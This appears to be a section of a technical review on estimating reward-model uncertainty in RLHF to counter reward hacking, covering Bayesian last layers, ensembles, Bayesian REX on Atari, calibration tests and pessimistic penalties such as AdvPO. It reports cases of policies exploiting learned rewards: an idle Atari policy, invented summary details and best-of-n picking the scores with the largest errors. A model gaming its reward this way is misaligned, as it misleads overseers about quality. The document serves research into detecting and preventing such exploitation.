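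The uncertainties also depend on the prior precision, λ. With λ = 1,000, the two responses would have uncertainties of 0.031 and 0.032, so 100 comparisons would have made almost no difference. A sensible value depends on the scale of the features, so developers have to tune it.

The free constant in comparisons causes the same problem here as in ensembles. If a third feature encodes the prompt's topic, its weight keeps its full prior uncertainty and inflates u for every response on that topic. Computing u(z_A − z_B), where B is a reference response to the same prompt, removes this inflation because the topic feature cancels.

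### Familiar features can be unconstrained

A similar-looking formula measures something else. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of a response as

U(z) = b √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), with M = λI + Σ (z_i⁺ z_i⁺ᵀ + z_i⁻ z_i⁻ᵀ)

The matrix M sums over single responses, while H sums over the differences between paired responses. The idea is that a new response's score should be more reliable if the training data contain similar responses.

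To see the difference, suppose that each of the 100 comparisons is between a response with features (1, 1) and one with features (0, 1). The feature differences are the same as before, so H does not change. M has diagonal entries 101 and 201 and off-diagonal entries of 100. Setting b = 1 gives

| Features of the new response | Laplace estimate, from differences | Zhang and colleagues' estimate, from single responses |
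|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The two estimates rank the responses in opposite orders. All 200 responses in the data have the second feature, so it is the most familiar feature, but no judgment provides evidence about its weight. Similarly, if every summary in a dataset has a formal tone, a new formal summary looks familiar, but labellers never compared a formal summary with an informal one, so their choices don't show whether they value formality.

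Familiarity and constraint are therefore different properties. They often go together, since labellers have rarely judged anything relevant to a very strange response. But if paired responses usually share a property, as is common when both come from the same policy, that property can be familiar even though the comparisons barely constrain its effect on the reward.

Zhang and colleagues support their formula with a theorem that the true reward lies, with high probability, within U plus a constant of the estimated reward if the network is infinitely wide and meets a technical condition on its training. The proof uses a step from problems in which each option receives its own outcome. With comparisons, the curvature of the loss comes only from feature differences, so that step looks doubtful when paired responses share features. In the example, b would have to be about 14 to allow for an error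 of 1 in the second weight. The uncertainty estimate for (1, 0) would then be about 2.0, ten times the Laplace figure.

In practice, they chose b by trying four values of b² from 1 to 15 and looking for one that kept uncertainty stable late in training while giving high reward on validation prompts. The resulting uncertainty estimates are better read as a ranking of responses than as confidence intervals.

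They also checked the estimate against known rewards, using the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues introduced. The gold models had 13 billion parameters, and the proxy and the policy had 7 billion. The proxy's training labels had random errors in 30% of pairs, and the proxy reached 69% accuracy on validation dialogues and 76% on summaries. The researchers then trained the policy for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to provoke severe overoptimization, and recorded responses every ten steps.

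On both tasks, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, similar in total size to the single 7-billion-parameter proxy, tracked the gap less well, and on summaries its uncertainty did not rise steadily as the gap widened. Using five such models did not help. A Gaussian process, a more flexible Bayesian method, worked about as well as the Bayesian last layer on dialogues when applied to the same features. On summaries, it gave a false alarm between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

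This is useful evidence that last-layer features can show when a policy is moving toward responses where the learned reward is less accurate, but weaker evidence that the formula finds where the training data stops constraining the reward. The policy was moving away from the training data throughout, so any measure of unfamiliarity would tend to rise along with the error. A sharper test would use familiar responses that differ in ways labellers never compared. Zhang and colleagues then used the estimate in an adversarial training objective.

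Both H and M require the comparisons on which the reward model was trained, and developers who download a reward model often don't have them. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this requirement. They take a group of responses to one prompt and ask how far the last-layer weights would have to move before a given response switched from above-average to below-average or the reverse:

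distance = |score − average score| / ‖features − average features‖

Subtracting the group's average features removes whatever the prompt contributes to every response's features, but the formula still treats every direction in weight space alike. Suppose two responses score above the average by the same amount, and their features differ from the average by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are at the same distance, although in the example the data determine the first weight five times as precisely as the second. The formula measures how sensitive a score is to an arbitrary change in the weights, but only the training data can show which changes are plausible.

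### What fixed features take for granted

All these calculations assume that the network computes the right features and that only their weights are uncertain. If the features discard a property, no weight in θ corresponds to it, so the posterior cannot represent uncertainty about it.

Suppose invented details make a summary look more informative, which raises the first feature, and the network's output does not show which details are invented. An accurate summary and a partly invented one may then both have features (1, 0). They would receive the same score and the same uncertainty of 0.20, even if people would strongly object to the inventions. The reward does not favour invention in itself, but nothing deters a policy from inventing details if that is an easy way to make summaries look informative.

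Assuming a linear reward has a similar effect. A response with features (10, 0) has an uncertainty of 2.0, ten times that of (1, 0), although no labeller compared responses that far apart. This growth reflects doubt about the slope but not the possibility that the reward bends, for example because a little of the feature helps and a lot does harm.

*RewardUQ* found that the performance of Bayesian last layers depended heavily on which model supplied the features, and was better when that model had already been tuned to predict human preferences. However, such tuning may remove information about properties that the human comparisons never tested, since learning to predict those comparisons does little to preserve it.

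When labels are biased, the uncertainty estimate can work as intended and still mislead. Suppose the first feature has no real value, but hurried labellers choose the response that has it 62% of the time. The learned weight will be about 0.5, while the true weight is 0.

| Comparisons | Uncertainty of the first weight | Distance of the learned weight from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | about 2.4 standard deviations |
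| 10,000 | 0.02 | about 24 standard deviations |

This is case (c), and more data only make the estimate more confident in the wrong value.

### Letting part of the network vary

One way to relax the assumption of fixed features is to include weights from inside the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters. The reward is no longer linear in these weights, so they approximate it by a straight line around the trained values:

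r(x, y; θ) ≈ r(x, y; θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Here g is the gradient of the reward, which measures how much the score changes with a small change in each adapter weight. The uncertainty is √(gᵀ H⁻¹ g), the last-layer formula with g in place of z. For a linear last layer the gradient is z, so the last-layer method is a special case.

Two responses with identical final features can now have different uncertainties if they produce different activity inside the network. The approximation still covers only small changes to one trained model, so it does not represent the very different features that another training run might have produced. Yang and colleagues built their estimate for a 70-million-parameter reward model and used the estimate to penalize uncertain responses in best-of-n sampling.

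They also combined the method with ensembles. Their formula for the uncertainty of the ensemble's average assumes that the members' errors are independent. If five members each have an uncertainty of 1, the formula gives 0.45 for their average. But if all five are uncertain because the same comparisons are missing, averaging them does not supply the missing information, and the uncertainty should stay near 1. The formula also leaves out any disagreement between the members' scores.

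*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps the distribution over last-layer weights to represent epistemic uncertainty and adds a distribution over the features to represent randomness in human preferences.

Cercola and colleagues use last-layer uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request. They draw one set of weights from the posterior and pick the response that scores highest under those weights. They then pair it with either a strong response or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or they mix the two criteria. With 1,400 comparisons labelled by another model, the best mixture raised the reward model's test accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7%, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, a single run reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random selection.

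These gains are small, the model is small, and the results do not show that choosing uncertain rivals caused the improvement. In the larger run, choosing strong rivals gave the 63.5%, while choosing the most uncertain ones gave 58.7%. The researchers also retrained the network's last two layers as labels arrived, so the features that the method treats as fixed changed between rounds.

Some Bayesian reward models do not measure how much the comparisons leave undetermined. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a network that reads example preferences in its prompt and outputs a distribution over the probability that one response beats another. They prove that, at the optimum of their training loss, the sharpness of this distribution depends only on the number of examples and on fixed settings. For a given number of examples,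 an ideally trained network would therefore be equally confident about every pair, whether or not the judgments are relevant to it.

### A posterior from ranked Atari games

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) is an early and unusually direct test of whether a posterior over last-layer weights exposes policies that exploit a learned reward. Its method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from recorded demonstrations of Atari video games, ranked from worst to best.

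The older Bayesian approach of Ramachandran and Amir has to work out optimal behaviour for every candidate reward. In these games that would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor per candidate. Rankings avoid the problem, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood needs only the total reward that a candidate assigns to each recording. If φ(s) denotes the 64 features of the game's state s, the total for a recording is

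R = Σ w · φ(s) = w · Φ, with Φ = Σ φ(s)

The sum Φ does not depend on the weights w, so the method computes it only once per recording. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of the Laplace approximation, repeatedly proposing a small random change to w and accepting or rejecting it according to how well the new weights fit the rankings. The resulting sequence of weights approximates a sample from the posterior. With 66 comparisons from twelve recordings, a laptop produced 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes.

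Brown and colleagues worried that a network that learned its features from the rankings alone would overfit and miss things that matter to the true reward. So before freezing the network, they also trained it to predict the player's actions, the next state and the time between two states, and to reconstruct the image on the screen.

To evaluate a policy, they computed its average Φ and multiplied it by each sampled w. This gave a distribution over the policy's total reward, which they summarized by its mean and 5th percentile. A policy with a high mean and a very low 5th percentile does well under most plausible rewards and terribly under some.

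They tested an exploit called the idle policy, which presses no buttons. In some games this keeps play going for up to 100,000 steps without scoring a point, so a learned reward that gives a little for each step of survival will overrate it. The table compares the idle policy with the best of four partially trained ones and, for Breakout, with a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

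| Game and policy | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partially trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest, partially trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout, partially trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

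In Beam Rider, the idle policy had the highest mean, but the posterior revealed the exploit because the policy's 5th percentile was far below that of any other policy. The posterior did not reveal the exploit in Seaquest, where even the cautious estimate was over 30 times as high for doing nothing as for playing well.

The rankings came from true game scores, so biased labels cannot explain the failure. Adding one ranked recording of idle play lowered the idle policy's mean to −321.7 and its 5th percentile to −578.2, so the features contained enough information to distinguish idling from playing. Rewards that penalize idling probably also fit the original rankings but had too little posterior probability to affect the 5th percentile. If so, this is a real example of case (b), hidden disagreement.

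The Breakout results show that a policy with high uncertainty can still behave well. The policy trained on the learned reward was by far the best but also looked by far the riskiest. The best recording scored only 32 points, so the data contained no evidence about a player who reaches the upper rows of bricks. The high uncertainty was therefore justified, but a rule that avoided uncertainty would have ranked the idle policy higher. After the researchers added one ranked recording of each of these two policies, the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

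In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of a policy trained on the true score with those of a policy trained on the learned reward. The true-score policy earned 2,135 points and the learned-reward policy earned 649. Yet the learned-reward policy had a higher predicted mean (68.1 against 36.7) and a higher 5th percentile (38.1 against 19.5). Optimizing the learned reward had produced behaviour that nearly all the sampled rewards overrated, so even choosing cautiously, by the 5th percentile, would have picked the worse policy.

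Other methods failed in different ways on the same games. Dropout on the last layer missed the idle exploit in Breakout, Seaquest and Enduro, a racing game. A five-member ensemble gave the idle policy a low score in all five games tested. But in Seaquest and Breakout, its average prediction also ranked the better partially trained policies below the worst one. The better policies played for longer, so the ensemble may have scored the idle policy low only because it undervalued long games in general.

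## Do the estimates track reward error before any optimization?

Penalizing uncertainty can only help if uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error. Researchers can test this assumption on a fixed set of responses before training any policy.

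A fair test requires knowing the reward model's error, which ordinary labels don't reveal. If 60% of labellers would prefer response A, a reward model that predicts 60% is exactly right, but 40% of individual labels will favour the other response. The tester therefore needs many labels for each comparison, or a stand-in labeller with known probabilities. The test should also compare error with uncertainty input by input, since an ensemble can have the right average spread but be uncertain about the wrong responses. Some of the responses should be unlike the training data, because optimization tends to produce such responses.

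### Good calibration can hide a poor uncertainty estimate

A reward model is calibrated if labellers choose a response 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%, and likewise for every other prediction. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and adds up the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of comparisons in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Calibration error tests the predicted preferences, not the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose labellers prefer the first response 90% of the time in half of the comparisons and 50% of the time in the other half. If all five members of an ensemble predict 70% for every comparison, the calibration error is zero, because labellers choose the first response 70% of the time overall. But every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and the members don't disagree at all.

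In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that pooling predictions lets errors in different subgroups cancel. They also found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy.

### A direct test on summaries

Gleave and Irving measured the two properties separately in 2022, using the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their main reward models had 417 million parameters, and some experiments used models with 117 million or 1.3 billion. The predicted preferences were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models.

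To measure error, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. For each test comparison they computed

- error: the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted probabilities and the oracle's
- uncertainty: the variance of the members' predicted probabilities

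The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if they put the comparisons in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. The researchers calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data for each member made no significant difference.

A correlation of 0.36 is not quite as bad as it looks. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on half of the comparisons and 2 on the other half. An estimate that identified the halves perfectly would have a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the size of the error, because many errors in the more uncertain half would be small by chance. If the standard deviations were 1 and 10, the correlation would be about 0.76. The low figure could therefore mean that the estimates were poor or that the comparisons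 differed little in their true uncertainty. Either way, disagreement was a weak guide to which individual predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the problem arose because all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, but they did not test this by pretraining several models. The correlation was still rising when the ensemble reached 42 members, and they speculated that thousands of members might be enough.

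The test covers one fairly narrow task and models that are small by current standards. The oracle is also a learned model, so the test cannot detect mistakes that the oracle and the ensemble share. For example, if both overrate long summaries, the test does not count that shared bias as error.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which comparisons people label, can test the estimates indirectly. If high uncertainty indicates where the data don't constrain the reward, labeling comparisons there should improve the model more than labeling randomly chosen ones.

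Gleave and Irving selected 4,096 human labels to train a 417-million-parameter model. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one by a fixed rule. One rule picked the comparison with the prediction closest to 50%, another picked the one on which ensemble members disagreed most, and a third picked the one with the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member. Over five training runs, none of the rules did significantly better than random choice, either on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

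The first rule favours comparisons that split labellers, but disagreement should mostly exclude that randomness. Gleave and Irving therefore mainly blamed poor uncertainty estimates, noting that a similar rule had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks in earlier work. They also acknowledged that their pool might have contained few especially informative comparisons.

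Later results are mixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* found that using uncertainty estimates to choose queries greatly reduced the number needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* matched the performance of standard training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, using nine-billion-parameter policies and a much larger reward model to simulate the labellers. But its algorithm also updated the policy and reward model as labels arrived, and changed the training signal to prevent a collapse in performance, so the tenfold saving does not measure the contribution of the uncertainty estimates alone.

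*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules that used the same kind of ensemble. The two best rules selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. They outperformed a rule that selected the most uncertain pair, so the most uncertain comparison is not always the most useful one to label. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

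Other experiments found no reliable benefit from using uncertainty to select data for labelling. *ActiveDPO* (2025) found that an existing uncertainty heuristic worked well on a Gemma model but did worse than random selection on Llama-2. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no gain in win rate on models of up to 7 billion parameters, while selection made each round of labelling and training about 20 times slower. It measured uncertainty by the randomness of the policy's outputs, so we can infer little from it about ensembles of reward models.

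Active learning is a noisy test of an uncertainty estimate. A good estimate doesn't help if all the available comparisons are equally informative, and a selection rule can succeed for reasons unrelated to reward error.

### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is a broader comparison with newer models. It tested four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters
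- 20 dropout masks applied to a policy trained directly on comparisons, with rewards inferred from its probabilities
- a Bayesian last layer

The researchers started with general-purpose Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork models of 0.6 to 8 billion that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the adapter and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required. They trained on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

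Each method gives a response an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that the model gets right with confidence, and the confident-false rate is the share it gets wrong with confidence. With w for the win rate (the share it gets right at all), *RewardUQ* combines the two in a ranking score:

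score = confident-true / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident-false / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

This score rewards accuracy as well as good uncertainty estimates. Here are three hypothetical models that all get 80% of comparisons right:

| Uncertainty estimate | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to flag mistakes | 50% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Unrelated to mistakes | 40% | 10% | 0.20 |
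| Zero for every response | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

The third model gives no warning but scores almost as well as the first. A high ranking score alone therefore doesn't show that an estimate finds errors, so one has to check the separate rates too.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both trained on the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the network frozen did much better with the Skywork models than with general-purpose Qwen models, where they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods. The researchers conclude that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for preferences.

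The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models grew. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. They did not isolate the cause, and their calibration plots show that smaller models were also slightly overconfident on the few comparisons where they made strong predictions.

Calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10. A similar measure for the intervals mostly stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This measure penalizes only bounds that the observed frequencies violate, so intervals wide enough to allow any probability would score perfectly.

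*RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty estimates without an optimization loop, so that the details of policy training don't obscure the quality of the estimates. Its evaluation pairs come from a different source than its training data, but no optimizer selected them to score highly under the reward models being tested.

### Responses unlike the training data

Most other tests stay close to the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had each method predict the ratings in a dataset's test set, then measured its error on the half it was least uncertain about. On one dataset, the mean squared error was 0.95 for dropout, 0.47 for an ensemble and 0.38 for their own method, compared with 1.48 for an ordinary reward model on a random half. The comparison does not include each method's error on the other half, so some of the improvement may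 come from better predictions overall.

Pan and colleagues use conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals on held-out data until they contain a chosen share of the true ratings, here 90%. This coverage is guaranteed for new responses only if they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Training a policy changes that distribution, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

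A reward model's errors can become more biased as well as larger when the data change. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter reward model that scores individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Its errors centred on zero on familiar problems. They were much larger on unfamiliar geometry problems, and on another unfamiliar set the model tended more strongly to overestimate the reward.

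The clearest recent evidence on disagreement under shift comes from models that predict how an environment will change, not from reward models. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) used an ensemble of five. Disagreement within the ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when actions were random. If reward models behave the same way, a test on familiar data would greatly overstate how useful their disagreement is elsewhere.

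Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement are not reliable substitutes for each other. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained with a stronger pull towards their starting point produced responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the reward ensemble disagreed more about them.

### From a benchmark to selected responses

Selecting the highest-scoring response can make a good uncertainty estimate unreliable, even if the kind of response doesn't change. Suppose 100 responses to a prompt are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of ±1.96 around a randomly chosen score contains the true value 95% of the time. The same interval around the highest score contains it only 8% of the time, because best-of-n picks the response with the largest positive error.

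A benchmark average can easily miss this. The chance that the winner of best-of-n comes from the top fraction δ of the policy's responses, as ranked by the reward model, is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

For n = 64 and δ = 1%, this is about 47%. A fault confined to the top 1% of responses barely affects an average over all responses but can affect almost half of the selected ones. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to argue for testing reward models on their highest-scoring responses.

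Their experiments also show that ordinary benchmarks are somewhat useful. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their specialized measure at predicting where limiting n would help. However, a test with 32 responses per prompt cannot rule out a failure at n = 1,000.

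*RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts performance in best-of-n sampling. Accuracy is a weaker predictor of reinforcement learning results. *RewardBench 2* found that these also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that reward benchmarks predict them poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a less accurate reward model can train a policy better than one that ranks every response correctly.

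These studies concern the accuracy of the reward, but uncertainty estimates have the same problem. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write, so even a very large sample from that policy may contain none of them. To test the estimate on such responses, researchers have to collect responses from policies during training and measure the reward again, as Zhang and colleagues did with their gold models.

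## How does a penalty on uncertainty change what the policy is trained to do?

An uncertainty estimate affects training only when a developer builds it into the reward. Developers usually do this through pessimism, which means lowering a response's reward when its estimated uncertainty is high. The size of the reduction depends on how the developer combines the scores and on whether the penalty applies to single responses or to the whole policy.

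### Three rules and one expression

Coste and colleagues tried three ways of turning an ensemble's scores for one response into a single reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which lets one dissenting member veto the response
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one problem. They treat the reward of a response as random, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. Now imagine an adversary who replaces p with a distribution Q in order to lower the expected reward, but who pays for moving away from p:

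effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Here β is the price of distorting the distribution. The solution takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q*(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/β), so the adversary shifts probability towards low scores.
2. The constant that makes Q* sum to 1 is 1/C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Hence log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C.
3. The cost β · KL(Q* ‖ p) is therefore −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q*[r] cancels the reward terms, which leaves

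effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For large β, this expands to

mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

As β grows, the penalty on distortion keeps the adversary from moving away from p, so only the mean remains. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the series stops after the second term, which gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

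Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspect response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56 (dividing by 10). A sound response gets 0.5 from all ten, so every rule gives it 0.5.

| Rule | Suspect response | Sound response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.5 | suspect |
| Minimum | −2 | 0.5 | sound |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.08 | 0.5 | sound |
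| Exact expression, β = 1 | −0.46 | 0.5 | sound |

If β is above about 2.4, the suspect response wins again because the exact expression gives it more than 0.5. If all ten models wrongly give the suspect response a 2, it wins under every rule, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

To see what this does to a policy, suppose that training also uses a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

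π₀(y|x) · exp(reward/β)

Suppose the starting policy π₀ produces the two responses equally often, and consider only these two. With β = 1, training on the mean makes the policy produce the suspect response 67% of the time. Training on the exact expression lowers this to 28%.

The variance rule is a poor approximation when the scores are far from normal. At β = 0.25, it gives the suspect response −3.92, which is below every model's score, while the exact expression gives −1.60. The rule can also lower a response's reward when one model's score for it goes up. If all ten models score a response 1, its reward is 1. If one of those scores rises to 5, the mean minus half the variance falls to 0.68, whereas the exact expression at β = 1 rises to 1.10.

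Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, which estimate the finer shape of the distribution badly. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. The exact expression depends heavily on rare low scores, which a small ensemble may miss. If each of five members had an independent 20% chance of giving the suspect response a score of −2, there would be a 33% chance that none of them did.

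They also suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, so that λ needs no tuning, though they note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. This looks risky at the coefficients developers use. With a coefficient of 0.05, λ would be 10, and the suspect response would get −24.4. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

Uncertainty doesn't by itself imply caution, either. A derivation that treats policy training as Bayesian inference gives a reward of β log E[exp(r/β)], which rises with disagreement. At β = 1, the suspect response would get 1.78. Pessimism is a separate choice the developer makes to guard against exploitation.

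### Penalizing a response or a whole policy

All these rules imagine a separate worst case for each response. But there is only one true reward, and a reward that is harsh on one response may be generous to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the single plausible reward that is worst for the policy overall. Their method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), uses the last-layer weights θ of a reward model, with trained values θ̂:

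max over π, min over θ of { average reward of π's responses − average reward of reference responses } − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The minimum is taken over the weights θ that satisfy (θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b², where M is a matrix built from the features of individual training responses and b sets the size of the region. The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as those that labellers preferred.

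Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the references. The inner minimum then has a closed form:

θ̂ · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

A penalty on single responses would instead compute the square root for each response and then average the results. The average length of several vectors is at least the length of their average, so the penalty on the whole policy is never larger than the averaged penalty on single responses.

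The difference can decide whether training accepts a policy. Suppose M is the identity matrix, b = 1 and θ̂ = (2, 0), where the first feature is informativeness and the second is length. Relative to the references, half of the policy's summaries have features (1, 3) and half have (1, −3), so the estimated average gain is 2.

- Penalizing each response subtracts √10 ≈ 3.16 and leaves −1.16, so the policy looks worse than the references.
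- Penalizing the whole policy subtracts 1 and leaves a gain of 1.

The second answer is the correct worst case for this policy, because if long summaries are bad then short ones are good, and the effects cancel. However, it guarantees only the average score. For example, with θ = (2, 1), which lies inside the region, the short summaries score 1 below the references while the long ones score 5 above them.

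The references also limit what the adversary can attack, because a policy whose average features match theirs receives no penalty. Without the references, the adversary could lower the weight of a property that the policy shares with every acceptable answer, such as a formal tone. Zhang and colleagues argue that references with a positive average true reward steer the policy in a good direction. This condition is hard to interpret for rewards learned from comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary.

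In the gold-model experiment, the policy trained with AdvPO stayed close to the starting policy, with a high gold reward and stable uncertainty. Seven-billion-parameter models were then trained on real human preferences, and the resulting policies were compared on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarization prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and three people voted when its two judgments disagreed or it declared a tie. Comparisons not listed in the table as wins or losses were ties.

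| AdvPO against | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| The same, with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| The same uncertainty estimate, applied to each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Three-model ensemble, penalty on each response | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

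AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries the references seem to explain much of the gain. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method about as badly as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Adding references to ordinary reinforcement learning closed much of the gap. AdvPO still won 55 to 39, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The experiment did not directly compare AdvPO without references to the penalty on each response, so it does not isolate the benefit of judging the policy as a whole.

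### Why pessimism should work in theory

The theoretical argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines a valid uncertainty estimate as one that, with high probability, bounds the error for every state and action at once. It assumes a dataset that records rewards rather than preferences.

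For a single decision, the proof is short. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the estimate and u the uncertainty, with |r̂ − r| ≤ u for every response. Let ŷ be the response with the highest r̂ − u, and y* any response one wants to compare it with. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − u(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2u(y*)

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because ŷ maximizes r̂ − u. The loss relative to y* is at most twice the uncertainty about y*, regardless of the uncertainty about other responses. Maximizing r̂ alone gives a bound of u(y*) + u(ŷ), and optimization tends to find a ŷ with a large error.

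Suppose a dataset has 100 noisy ratings of a good response with true reward 1, and one rating each of 100 worthless responses with true reward 0. The noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating among the worthless responses will be about 2.5 on average, so maximizing the estimated reward almost always picks a worthless response. Subtracting 3.5 standard errors from each estimate lowers the good response to about 0.65 and the highest-rated worthless one to about −1. That margin is wide enough that all 101 true rewards lie within it of their estimates with about 95% probability.

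Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend the argument to human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features, as in a Bayesian last layer. Around the best-fitting weights they draw a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value in that region. Its loss is at most

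C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) · √( gᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹g )

Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, B a limit on the size of the weights, λ a small positive number and C an unspecified constant. The vector g is the comparison policy's average features minus a fixed reference vector. The matrix Σ summarises the directions in which the compared responses differ, so the last factor is large if the comparison policy relies on features that labellers never compared.

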